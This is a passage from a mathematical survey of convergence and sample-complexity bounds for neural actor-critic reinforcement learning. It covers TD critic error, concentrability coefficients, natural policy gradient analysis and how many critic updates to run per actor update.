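With $\rho=0$, the difference falls to a tenth of its size in four updates, while the common part takes 45. With $\rho=0.9$, the common part takes only about 23 updates, but the difference takes 45. The actor uses only the difference, because the common part cancels in the advantage. A kernel that treats the two actions as nearly alike therefore slows the critic's learning of the difference, even though it speeds up learning of the common part.

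This can easily happen by accident. For the limiting ReLU kernel, two unit-length inputs about 13 degrees apart have a kernel value 0.9 times that of identical inputs. If an encoding joins state features to a one-hot code for the action, two actions in the same state are about that close when the state features make up 97 per cent of the input's squared length.

The example also shows that the factor $1-\gamma$ is a worst case. For the common part $\Delta(x')=\Delta(x)$, and the inequality above holds with equality. For the difference, $\Delta(x')$ is independent of $\Delta(x)$ and the factor is 1. Tian and colleagues keep this information by measuring the error with

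$$\mathcal N(\Delta)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Delta(x)^2]+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\Delta(x')-\Delta(x))^2\big],$$

which equals the middle expression of the inequality exactly.

### Adding noise, finite width and approximation error

The real critic follows single sampled transitions and uses the network itself, not its linearisation. Let $\sigma^2$ bound the variance of a sampled update around its mean. It is of order $R^2$, since the ball limits how large the outputs can get. The projection never increases the distance to $w^*$, and Cai and colleagues obtain, for each update,

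$$\mathbb{E}\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2\le\mathbb{E}\|w_t-w^*\|^2-\big(2\beta(1-\gamma)-8\beta^2\big)\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]+\beta^2\sigma^2+4\beta R\,\mathbb{E}\|\bar g-\bar g_0\|+2\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\bar g-\bar g_0\|^2.$$

The bound here has $4\beta R$ where the paper has $2\beta R$, because two points in the ball can be $2R$ apart. The order of the result is the same.

Summing over $H$ updates cancels the intermediate distances, and dividing by $H$ bounds the average squared error. Without noise, a constant step size $\beta=(1-\gamma)/8$ gives a rate of $1/H$. With noise, the starting distance contributes about $R^2/(\beta H)$ and the noise about $\beta\sigma^2$, so the best step size is of order $1/\sqrt H$ and the rate slows to $1/\sqrt H$. Once $H\ge(8/(1-\gamma))^2$, which is 6,400 for $\gamma=0.9$, these two terms sum to at most $(R^2+\sigma^2)/((1-\gamma)\sqrt H)$.

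The width terms come, as before, from ReLU units that change sign. Because the squared movements of the units add up to at most $R^2$, the average share of inputs on which a unit changes sign is at most of order $R/\sqrt m$. The squared linearisation error is then of order $R^3/\sqrt m$. The same holds for $\|\bar g-\bar g_0\|^2$, but the recursion contains the unsquared norm multiplied by $R$, which gives the $R^{5/2}m^{-1/4}$ term in the final bound.

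This step assumes that, for every unit vector $u$ and every $\tau\ge0$, the probability under $\mu$ that $|u\cdot x|\le\tau$ is at most $c_0\tau$. Taking $\tau=0$, no single input can have positive probability, because some $u$ is perpendicular to it. The theorem therefore covers continuous state spaces but not finite ones.

What remains is the distance from the fixed point to the true values. The triangle inequality and the contraction of $\Pi_{\mathcal F}\mathcal T^\pi$ give

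$$\|f_{\mathrm{lin}}(\cdot\,;w^*)-Q^\pi\|_\mu\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\|\Pi_{\mathcal F}Q^\pi-Q^\pi\|_\mu,$$

so TD may be worse than the best function in the class by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Together, for the critic with averaged weights,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-Q^\pi(x))^2\big]\le\frac{32(R^2+\sigma^2)}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt H}+\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}\|\Pi_{\mathcal F}Q^\pi-Q^\pi\|_\mu^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}+O\big(R^3m^{-1/2}+R^{5/2}m^{-1/4}\big).$$

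The left-hand side is a squared error. Its root falls as $H^{-1/4}$, which is where the term $C_2/H^{1/4}$ in the invented theorem comes from.

### Data from a single trajectory

The argument so far assumes that each transition is drawn independently from $\mu$. On a single trajectory, the current weights and the next state both depend on the last few states. So, given the current weights, the next sample no longer follows $\mu$, and the expected update differs from $\bar g$.

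The usual way to handle correlated samples uses the mixing time $\tau$, the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is within a small tolerance of $\mu$ from any starting state. The weights from $\tau$ steps ago are almost independent of the present state, and they have since moved by at most a multiple of $\tau\beta$. The error in the mean update is therefore of order $\tau\beta$, and the noise term in the recursion grows from $\beta^2\sigma^2$ to about $\tau\beta^2\sigma^2$. With $\beta=1/\sqrt{\tau H}$ the rate becomes $\sqrt{\tau/H}$, so a trajectory of $H$ steps gives about the same accuracy as $H/\tau$ independent samples.

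If the distance to $\mu$ shrinks by a tenth at every step, getting within 0.001 takes about 66 steps. A slower chain needs proportionally more steps. Tian and colleagues also assume that the trajectory starts in the stationary distribution, which an algorithm can only approximate by discarding the first steps. A batch critic would have to discard these steps after every actor update.

Bounds of this type also need the projection, which limits how far the weights can move in $\tau$ steps. *A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Orabona, 2025) removes it for linear critics on a single trajectory by reducing the step size by logarithmic factors and proving that the expected squared length of the weights then stays bounded. The bound contains no mixing constant, but the theorem requires $\log H\ge 2/\log^3(1/q)$, where $q$ is the factor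 by which the distance to $\mu$ shrinks per step. This means about 400 updates for $q=0.5$ and $e^{1710}$ for $q=0.9$, so the theorem covers only chains that mix very fast. The theorem also requires linearly independent features, which a network with more weights than state-action pairs cannot have.

### Which later bounds improved the rate and which the width

Some papers use $\epsilon$ for the squared error and others for its root. The table below uses it for the squared error and omits logarithms, constants and approximation error.

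| Work | Network | Data | Weights kept in | Updates | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | one hidden layer, ReLU | independent | ball | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |
| Xu and Gu | deep, ReLU | one trajectory | ball | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-6}$ |
| Cayci and colleagues, early stopping | one hidden layer, ReLU | independent | no projection | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | $\epsilon^{-3}$ |
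| Cayci and colleagues, max-norm | one hidden layer, ReLU | independent | a small ball per unit | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-1}$ |
| Tian and colleagues | deep, smooth | either | ball | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Ke and colleagues | deep, smooth | one trajectory | ball | $\epsilon^{-1}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |

*A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation* (Xu and Gu, 2019) extends the theory to deep networks and to data from one trajectory, but it improves neither exponent and its bound has a width term of $m^{-1/6}$. The step size in the theorem contains $T$ where the proof uses $\sqrt T$. With the printed value, the first term of the bound would not shrink as $T$ grows.

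Xu and Gu analyze Q-learning, which replaces the next action in the TD target with the action that has the highest estimated value. The next state-action pair then no longer follows the distribution of the data, so the Cauchy–Schwarz step fails. Xu and Gu therefore assume that the policy collecting the data is close enough to the greedy one. Cai and colleagues make a similar assumption for their Q-learning theorem and call it strong. With two equally likely actions and a critic that can change one action's value without changing the other's, their condition fails for every $\gamma$ above 0.71. An actor-critic algorithm avoids the problem because its critic evaluates the policy that produced the data.

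*Sample Complexity and Overparameterization Bounds for Temporal Difference Learning* (Cayci, Satpathi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same unit-by-unit projection as Çaycı and colleagues. Projecting the whole weight vector onto a ball lets a few units move far and change sign on many inputs. Limiting each unit separately prevents this and reduces the squared linearisation error from order $1/\sqrt m$ to order $1/m$, where $m$ is the network width. The paper's recursion also multiplies the linearisation error by the critic's root error, because an accurate critic has small TD errors on average. Both improvements depend on the assumption that the network class can represent the value function.

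The analysis also covers TD with no projection. The proof shows that, with high probability, no unit's weights leave a small ball before a chosen stopping time. The ball has to grow as the target error shrinks, so this version needs more width and more updates.

The improved exponent comes with large constants. With $\gamma=0.9$, ten input dimensions, a failure probability of 0.01 and $R$ just above 1 (which suits value functions no larger than 0.5), the max-norm version requires about 90,000 updates and a width of about three billion to guarantee a root error of 0.4.

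Tian and colleagues reduced the width to $\epsilon^{-2}$ for deep networks with smooth activations and kept the rate at $1/\sqrt H$. They compare the critic with the best network in the ball, not with the linearised fixed point, and they need no condition on the policy beyond mixing. But their bound on the squared error contains the approximation error to the first power, while the bound of Cai and colleagues contains its square, so Tian and colleagues' guarantee is weaker when the class fits the values closely.

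Tian and colleagues present their fixed projection radius as an advance on Xu and Gu, whose radius shrinks as $m^{-1/2}$. Much of that difference comes from notation. Xu and Gu start from weights of variance $1/m$ and multiply the output by $\sqrt m$, so in the scaling used here their radius does not depend on the width $m$. The network formula that Tian and colleagues print also divides by $\sqrt m$ one extra time. Taken literally, this formula would let weights in a ball of fixed radius change the outputs only by order $1/\sqrt m$, and extra width would not help the critic fit larger values. Their bound is informative under the usual scaling.

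*An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Ke, Wen and Zhang, 2024) reduced the number of updates from $\epsilon^{-2}$ to $\epsilon^{-1}$ on one trajectory, while keeping the width at $\epsilon^{-2}$. Earlier proofs for linear critics reached that rate using curvature, a lower bound on how much the outputs change when the weights move. This bound is zero in a wide network because some weight directions don't change any output, so Ke and colleagues instead use what they call a subspace analysis.

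Lee and Orabona warn that for linear critics the constant in such fast rates grows with the inverse square of the curvature, so a fast rate can be worse than a slow one for realistic $H$. In the two-action example, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.9 lowers the curvature for the difference between actions from 0.5 to 0.05, which increases the inverse square a hundredfold.

In the newest result, *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study finite-width ReLU critics outside the lazy regime, so the features change during training. They prove that the initial error shrinks exponentially in the number of updates, up to sampling and width errors, but only for a family of environments they constructed for the purpose.

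### Mean squared error and bias

All the neural bounds above concern the mean squared error, which is the sum of the critic's squared bias and its variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-Q^\pi(x))^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}f(x)-Q^\pi(x)\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}f(x).$$

Suppose there is one state and one action, and the reward has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. With $\gamma=0.9$ the true value is 5. A critic that starts at 0 and uses $\beta=0.1$ reduces its expected error by one per cent per update, so after 1,000 updates the bias is about 0.0002. But because the rewards are noisy, the estimate's standard deviation settles at about 0.7. Averaging 100 independent critics would reduce that to 0.07 and leave the bias unchanged. An actor that averages many updates benefits in the same way if the critic's errors are independent enough to cancel.

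For a linear critic with independent samples, the expected weights follow the mean update exactly, because the update is linear in the weights. The factors in the two-action example are therefore the rates at which the bias shrinks. *Towards Parameter-Free Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for the final weights of a linear critic. The part of the bound that depends on the starting point falls exponentially in $H$, while the part due to noise falls only as $1/H$.

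This recursion does not hold exactly for a neural critic, because of linearisation error and projection, or even for a linear critic when the data are correlated. A mean squared error of $\epsilon$ still limits the bias to $\sqrt\epsilon$. When the mean squared error shrinks at the $1/\sqrt H$ rate, this bound is only of order $H^{-1/4}$, even if the true bias is far smaller.

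## Bounding the actor's error when the critic is imperfect

The critic's bound covers one fixed policy. The actor changes the policy $K$ times, each time using slightly wrong estimates, so the proof must show that these errors do not accumulate. It tracks a distance between the current policy and the best policy $\pi^*$. This distance shrinks whenever the gap in reward between the two policies is larger than the errors.

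### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford proved in 2002 that for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

In the proof, the sum of $\gamma^k\big(r_k+\gamma V^\pi(s_{k+1})-V^\pi(s_k)\big)$ along a run of $\pi'$ telescopes to the total discounted reward minus $V^\pi(s_0)$, and the expected value of this difference is the left-hand side. Given $s_k$ and $a_k$, the expected value of each term in parentheses is $A^\pi(s_k,a_k)$.

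In the toy example, let $\pi$ always stay and $\pi'$ move immediately. The advantage of moving under $\pi$ is 4, and $\pi'$ spends a discounted fraction 0.1 of its time in state 1, so the difference in value is $10\times0.1\times4=4$. This matches the values computed directly, 9 for $\pi'$ and 5 for $\pi$.

Taking $\pi'=\pi^*$ and writing $d^*$ for $d^{\pi^*}$ gives the form that the proof uses:

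$$(1-\gamma)\big(J^*-J(\pi)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^*}\sum_a\big(\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The values belong to the current policy, but the states are those that the best policy visits.

### The natural policy gradient

The natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade introduced in 2001, multiplies the gradient by the (pseudo)inverse of the Fisher matrix,

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)^\top\big].$$

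The algorithm never has to invert this matrix. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, use the fact that the resulting direction is, up to a factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, the vector $w$ for which $w\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ best fits the advantage in least squares. For a softmax actor with one score per state-action pair the fit is exact, and the update adds a multiple of the advantage to each score. With the factor absorbed into the step size $\alpha$ and the critic's estimate $\hat Q_k$ in place of the true values, the new policy is

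$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\alpha\hat Q_k(s,a)}}{Z_k(s)},\qquad Z_k(s)=\sum_{a'}\pi_k(a'\mid s)\,e^{\alpha\hat Q_k(s,a')}.$$

Using $Q$ instead of the advantage changes nothing, because a function of the state alone cancels in $Z_k$.

The plain gradient scales each score's change by the probability of reaching the state and choosing the action. The natural gradient removes both factors. For the toy policy that moves with probability 0.001, with $\alpha=1$ and exact values, one plain update raises the probability to about 0.0011. Two natural updates raise it to 0.05 and then to 0.45.

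### How the divergence telescopes

Let $D_k$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_k$, averaged over the best policy's states:

$$D_k=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^*}\sum_a\pi^*(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies agree on those states. Substituting the update gives

$$D_k-D_{k+1}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^*}\Big[\alpha\sum_a\pi^*(a\mid s)\hat Q_k(s,a)-\log Z_k(s)\Big].$$

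Suppose that in every state the estimates lie in an interval of width $B$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on exponential averages, then gives $\log Z_k(s)\le\alpha\sum_a\pi_k(a\mid s)\hat Q_k(s,a)+\alpha^2B^2/8$. Write $e_k=\hat Q_k-Q^{\pi_k}$ for the critic's error. Combining the last two displays with the lemma yields

$$(1-\gamma)\big(J^*-J(\pi_k)\big)\le\frac{D_k-D_{k+1}}{\alpha}+\frac{\alpha B^2}{8}+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^*}\sum_a\big(\pi_k(a\mid s)-\pi^*(a\mid s)\big)\,e_k(s,a).$$

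Summing over $K$ updates cancels every divergence except the first and last. The last is at least zero. The first is at most $\log|\mathcal A|$ if the actor starts by choosing uniformly among its $|\mathcal A|$ actions. With $\alpha=\sqrt{8\log|\mathcal A|/(KB^2)}$,

$$\frac1K\sum_{k}\big(J^*-J(\pi_k)\big)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[B\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{2K}}+\frac1K\sum_k\mathcal E_k\right],$$

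where $\mathcal E_k$ is the last term of the previous inequality. This is where the $C_1/\sqrt K$ of the invented theorem comes from. The errors enter as an average, so they do not compound from one update to the next.

With two actions, $B=10$ and $\gamma=0.9$, reducing the first term below 1 takes about 3,500 actor updates. An exact critic allows a better bound. Each update then improves the policy in every state, and $\log Z_k$, computed with advantages, is at most $\alpha$ times that improvement when both are averaged over $d^*$. Because the improvements telescope, Agarwal and colleagues need at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ updates to reach error $\epsilon$, or 200 for $\epsilon=1$, and their guarantee holds for the last policy. With an imperfect critic, an update can make the policy worse, so this argument fails and the bound covers only the average over updates.

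The $1/K$ rate also cannot be improved for some step sizes. In *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient*, Barua and Khodadadian (2026) prove that for tabular problems with a fixed number of steps $L$, exact updates with step size $1/L$ need on the order of $L^2/\epsilon$ iterations in the worst case.

### Why the critic's error is multiplied

The critic learns from data that the current policy generates, so its bound controls the error under some distribution $\mu_k(s)\pi_k(a\mid s)$. The term $\mathcal E_k$ contains the error in the states of $d^*$, once for the actions of $\pi_k$ and once for those of $\pi^*$. To pass from one distribution to the other, the proof multiplies and divides by $\mu_k$ and applies Cauchy–Schwarz:

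$$\mathcal E_k\le(\psi_k+\varphi_k)\,\|e_k\|_{\mu_k},$$

$$\psi_k^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_k}\Big[\Big(\frac{d^*(s)}{\mu_k(s)}\Big)^2\Big],\qquad\varphi_k^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_k,\pi_k}\Big[\Big(\frac{d^*(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\mu_k(s)\,\pi_k(a\mid s)}\Big)^2\Big].$$

These are concentrability coefficients. The first compares only states, and the second compares state-action pairs. Both equal 1 if the current policy behaves like the best one, and they grow when the best policy reaches states or state-action pairs that the current policy rarely reaches. *Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2019) assumes that one constant bounds both coefficients for every policy in the run.

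The toy critic values "move" at 0 instead of 9, so it ranks the two actions wrongly. If the policy moves with probability 0.001 and the critic is exact elsewhere, its root mean squared error is still only 0.28. A small bound on the critic's error therefore does not guarantee that it ranks actions correctly. If the critic trains on the policy's discounted visitation distribution, $\psi_k=9.5$ and $\varphi_k=10.0$. A root mean squared error of 0.05 then makes the bound on the actor's error about 10, the largest gap possible with rewards between 0 and 1.

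If the critic trains on the stationary distribution, as in Wang and colleagues, the coefficients are infinite here because that distribution gives state 1 probability 0, while $d^*$ gives it probability 0.1.

Not all of the critic's error needs such a large multiplier. Agarwal and colleagues separate the approximation error from the estimation error, which comes from having too few samples. For a critic that is linear in fixed features $\phi$, estimation error is an error in the weights. It transfers between distributions with the factor

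$$\kappa=\sup_w\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[(w\cdot\phi)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[(w\cdot\phi)^2]},$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of starting state-action pairs and $d^*$ here pairs the best policy's states with uniformly random actions. Some starting distribution always keeps $\kappa$ polynomial in the number of features, however many states there are. The approximation error still carries a density ratio. A linearised network has $md$ features, so this bound on $\kappa$ becomes weaker as the network gets wider.

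### Exploration and entropy regularisation

One remedy is to start training runs from many states. Every policy's discounted visitation is at least $(1-\gamma)$ times the starting distribution $\rho$, so $\psi_k$ is at most $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\rho(s)}$, whatever the actor does. The goal can still be measured from the original starting state. The table gives the coefficients for the toy example, with the goal always measured from state 1.

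| Training starts in | Probability of "move" | State coefficient $\psi$ | State-action coefficient $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| state 1 | 0.001 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| either state, equally often | 0.001 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| state 1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| either state, equally often | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Varied starting states provide state coverage, but action coverage depends on the policy. Barua and Khodadadian avoid this problem by letting the algorithm sample a transition from any state-action pair it chooses. Their last-iterate bound contains no concentrability coefficient, but few real environments allow such sampling. An online algorithm can instead mix some random actions into the policy and reduce their share over time.

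Çaycı and colleagues use entropy regularisation. They add $\lambda$ times the policy's entropy, $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, to the reward in each state. In their algorithm, the actor's weights follow

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha u-\alpha\lambda\big(\theta-\theta(0)\big),$$

where $u$ estimates the natural gradient direction and the algorithm limits each unit's part of $u$ to length $R/\sqrt m$. The last term pulls the weights back towards their initial values. For step sizes up to $1/\lambda$, no unit can therefore move further than $R/(\lambda\sqrt m)$. The scores then stay within $\pm R/\lambda$, apart from linearisation error, and every action keeps a probability of at least

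$$\pi_{\min}\approx\frac{e^{-2R/\lambda}}{|\mathcal A|}.$$

Çaycı and colleagues call this persistence of excitation, a term from control theory for inputs that keep varying enough for learning to continue. They then only need to assume that the state coefficient is bounded by $C_\infty$, and their multiplier is $C_\infty(1+1/\pi_{\min})$.

The floor is positive but can be tiny. With $R=1$, $\lambda=0.1$ and two actions, it is about $10^{-9}$, so the multiplier is about a billion. Regularisation also changes the goal. The best policy for the regularised reward can fall short of $J^*$ by up to $\lambda\log|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.69 here for $\gamma=0.9$. Reducing that gap to 0.1 takes $\lambda\approx0.014$, which lowers the floor to below $10^{-60}$. The actor's real probabilities may be much larger than these worst-case floors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

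In return, the regularised problem converges faster. The entropy term multiplies the divergence $D_k$ by $1-\alpha\lambda$ at each update, in addition to the decrease due to the reward gap. With step sizes falling as $1/(\lambda k)$, the $1/\sqrt K$ term becomes $\log K/(\lambda K)$.

For the original reward, Çaycı and colleagues let $\lambda$ shrink as $1/\sqrt K$. The floor then vanishes, so they assume a bound on the state-action coefficient instead. Their constants still contain $1/\pi_{\min}$, which would grow exponentially in $\sqrt K$. This factor seems unnecessary because the Cauchy–Schwarz step above needs only $\psi_k$ and $\varphi_k$.

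### Plain policy gradient and stationary points

The telescoping argument depends on the multiplicative update. For plain gradient ascent, the usual proof instead shows that each step raises $J$ unless the gradient is small. Wang and colleagues use this argument to prove that the smallest squared gradient over $K$ updates of a neural actor is bounded by a term of order $1/\sqrt K$ plus error terms. Because they project the weights onto a ball, they measure the step that projection allows instead of the raw gradient. The critic's error in this bound is multiplied by $\sqrt K$, because the proof multiplies it by the distance the weights could move, up to $2R$, and divides by the step size $1/\sqrt K$.

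As in the toy example, a small gradient does not guarantee a good policy. Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain of $L+2$ states with four actions in each, where only the far end gives a reward. For $L=600$, a policy that chooses the right action with probability below $1/4$ in every state has a gradient smaller than $10^{-71}$, yet its value is at least 75 below the best. Many higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape saddle points do not help. The ratio of the best policy's state frequencies to the current policy's is of order $4^L$.

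Several conditions rule this out. If the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, with one per state-action pair, the gap is at most

$$J^*-J(\pi)\le\max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{d^\pi(s)}\;\max_{\bar\pi}\,(\bar\pi-\pi)\cdot\nabla_\pi J(\pi),$$

so a stationary point is optimal if the policy reaches every state that the best policy visits. With a softmax table, the gradient can also vanish because the policy has almost stopped choosing a good action. Agarwal and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent still reaches the best policy in the limit if every state has positive starting probability. They conjecture that this can take exponentially long.

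Adding a log barrier to the objective, a multiple of the average of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over all state-action pairs, gives a polynomial rate. At any point where the gradient of the new objective is small enough, every action with a non-negative advantage has probability at least $1/(2|\mathcal A|)$. Entropy penalises small probabilities much less than the barrier, because entropy never exceeds $\log|\mathcal A|$, while the barrier tends to minus infinity as any probability tends to zero.

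For a neural actor, Wang and colleagues give a condition on what the network can represent. Let $\sigma$ be the policy's discounted distribution over state-action pairs, $\sigma^*$ that of the best policy, and

$$g(s,a)=\frac{\sigma^*(s,a)}{\sigma(s,a)}-\frac{d^*(s)}{d^\pi(s)}.$$

By the performance difference lemma, $(1-\gamma)(J^*-J(\pi))=\mathbb{E}_\sigma[g\,A^\pi]$, because the second ratio in $g$ depends only on the state and the advantage averages to zero over the actions in each state. At a stationary point $\hat\theta$, $\mathbb{E}_\sigma[A^\pi\,\nabla f\cdot(\theta-\hat\theta)]\le0$ for every $\theta$ in the ball. If some $\theta$ in the ball makes $\nabla f\cdot(\theta-\hat\theta)$ equal to $g$, the gap $J^*-J(\pi)$ is zero. Otherwise, the gap is at most a multiple of the error in approximating $g$ in this form.

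This condition involves the same ratios as concentrability. For the toy policy that moves with probability 0.001, $g$ is about 101 at "move". The limiting ReLU kernel is $1/2$ at a single input, so the weights would have to travel a distance of at least 143 to represent $g$. The linearisation error grows with the square of the radius, so a ball that large requires a very wide network.

### What a neural actor adds

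The telescoping argument requires the multiplicative update to hold in the states of $d^*$, including those the actor has not sampled. A tabular actor can satisfy this exactly, but updating a neural actor's shared weights changes its scores in all states at once, so the proof must show that the change is close to $\alpha\hat Q_k$.

Wang and colleagues obtain this from compatibility, a condition that Sutton and colleagues introduced for general function approximators. It requires the gradient of the critic's advantage with respect to the critic's weights to equal the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ with respect to the actor's weights. If both networks have the same features $\phi(s,a)$, the critic is $\phi\cdot\omega$ and the least-squares problem for the natural gradient has the solution $w=\omega$. The natural gradient step then adds $\alpha\omega$ to the actor's weights, which adds $\alpha\hat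 Q_k$ to every score.

Two wide networks that share an architecture and initial weights have nearly the same gradients throughout training, so they are approximately compatible. The bound includes an extra error term for the remaining difference. Solving the least-squares problem with a finite batch of samples from the current policy adds another error, and concentrability coefficients multiply this error too.

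Their actor scores actions by $\tau f(s,a;\theta)$, where $\tau$ starts at zero and increases by $\alpha$ at each update. The weights $\theta$ are a running average of the update directions, so they stay inside the projection ball, while the growing $\tau$ still lets the policy become nearly deterministic. However, $\tau$ also multiplies the linearisation error. At every update, that error changes the log-probabilities by an amount that does not shrink with $\alpha$, and the telescoping argument divides this amount by $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1/\sqrt K$, $\tau$ grows to $\sqrt K$ and $1/\alpha$ equals $\sqrt K$, so this part of the bound grows as $K/m^{1/4}$. The $C_3\sqrt K/m^{1/4}$ term in the invented theorem arises the same way, but without the growing $\tau$.

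Çaycı and colleagues use separate actor and critic networks, which can differ in width. The actor finds its update direction by fitting the critic's advantages on samples, so its own features must be able to represent the values of every policy encountered during training. This is easy for one fixed value function. They assume that each value function is an average over random initial weights, which a network of width $m$ approximates with an average over $m$ independent units, so the mean squared error is at most of order $1/m$.

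In training, however, the policy $\pi_k$ depends on the initial weights, and so does its value function. The units' contributions are then no longer independent, so the averaging argument fails. Çaycı and colleagues therefore prove a bound that holds for all the value functions at once. They assume that each value function is a linear combination of the same $n$ functions, with coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The unsquared error is then still of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithms and a factor of $d^{1/4}$, and depends on $n$ only through $\sqrt{\log n}$. The assumption is stronger than the critic needs, since the critic fits only one value function at a time.

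Their theorem requires an actor of width $\epsilon^{-4}$ but a critic of width only $\epsilon^{-2}$. Judging by their formula, the $\epsilon^{-4}$ comes from replacing the actor's network with its linearisation inside the softmax, because the error in the action probabilities is bounded only by the square root of the error in the log-probabilities. They attribute the difference to the uniform requirement instead, but the uniform approximation term needs a width of only $\epsilon^{-2}$.

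## Choosing how many critic updates to run per actor update

With a batch critic, the actor's bound and the critic's bound can be combined directly, because the actor's bound holds for any sequence of value estimates, with a penalty for their errors, and the critic's bound limits those errors for any frozen policy. The number $H$ of critic updates per actor update then largely determines how much data the combined theorem needs. To reach a gap of $e$ between the best policy and the learned one, published theorems with neural critics require from about $e^{-2}$ to about $e^{-14}$ samples.

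### Joining the two bounds

Suppose that one constant $C$ bounds the sum $\psi_k+\varphi_k$ of the concentrability coefficients at every actor update, and that the actor applies the multiplicative update exactly. Inserting the critic's bound into the telescoped inequality for the actor gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\big[J^*-J(\pi_k)\big]\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[B\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{2K}}+\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{c}{H^{1/4}}+\sqrt2\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}\Big)+C\cdot O\big(R^{5/4}m^{-1/8}\big)\right],$$

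where $c=\sqrt{32(R^2+\sigma^2)}$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ is the largest approximation error over the $K$ policies. A neural actor adds width terms of its own.

This substitution is valid because the actor is frozen during each critic run. The $k$-th run uses only new data, so, conditional on everything that happened earlier, the critic evaluates one fixed policy $\pi_k$ from that policy's own samples, and the same bound applies at every $k$. In the algorithm of Wang and colleagues, each critic run restarts from the initial weights, so no error carries over from one run to the next. The restart also discards what the critic has learned, which is why the method uses so much data.

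The separation is incomplete because all $K$ critic runs start from the same random weights. The policies depend on those weights through the earlier runs, even when each run uses new data. Naskar and Aggarwal therefore condition on the initial weights, show that with high probability the linearisation is accurate uniformly over the projection ball, and then average only over the data. Their approximation assumption must accordingly hold for every policy the actor can represent.

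### The sample cost of a given accuracy

The following calculation is an illustration. It sets all constants to 1, takes the width as unlimited and assumes no approximation error, so that

$$\text{gap}\approx K^{-1/2}+\sqrt{\text{critic's squared error}}.$$

Reducing the actor's term to $e$ takes $K=e^{-2}$ actor updates. The number of critic updates depends on how fast the critic's error falls.

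| What the proof knows about the critic | Critic updates $H$ | Samples $KH$ | Samples at $e=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error falls as $H^{-1/2}$ | $K^2$ | $e^{-6}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Squared error falls as $1/H$ | $K$ | $e^{-4}$ | $10^{8}$ |
| Only the bias matters, and it is cheap to reduce | about 1 | $e^{-2}$ | $10^{4}$ |

The same calculation shows how to divide a fixed sample budget between $K$ actor updates and $H$ critic updates per actor update. With a million samples and a squared error of $H^{-1/2}$, setting $K=100$ and $H=10{,}000$ gives a gap of 0.2. Changing to $K=H=1{,}000$ raises the gap only to 0.21, while changing to $K=10$ and $H=100{,}000$ raises it to 0.37. If the squared error falls as $1/H$, the best split is $K=H=1{,}000$, with a gap of 0.06.

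Constants change $H$ far more than they change $K$. In the toy example with a policy that moves with probability 0.001, the two concentrability coefficients add up to 19.5, so the critic's root error must be 19.5 times smaller. This multiplies $H$ by about 145,000 if the critic's squared error falls at the $H^{-1/2}$ rate, and by about 380 if it falls at the $1/H$ rate.

### Two theorems that train the critic by TD

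Wang and colleagues prove that the best of $K$ policies has a gap of order $1/\sqrt K$ when the width $m$ is of order $K^6$, the actor averages each update over $K^2$ samples, and the critic makes at least $m$ updates per run. A gap of order $e$ therefore takes $K=e^{-2}$ policies, with a width of order $e^{-12}$, the same order of critic updates per run, and a total of order $e^{-14}$ samples.

Most of that total comes from tying $H$ to the width. Wang and colleagues do so to make the critic's sampling error smaller than its width error, but a much smaller $H$ is enough for the gap of $1/\sqrt K$. Setting $H=K^2$ in the critic bound of Cai and colleagues, which the theorem uses, gives a critic root error of order $1/\sqrt K$. The critic and the actor would then each use $K^3=e^{-6}$ samples in total, with no change to the width. This matches the first row of the illustration.

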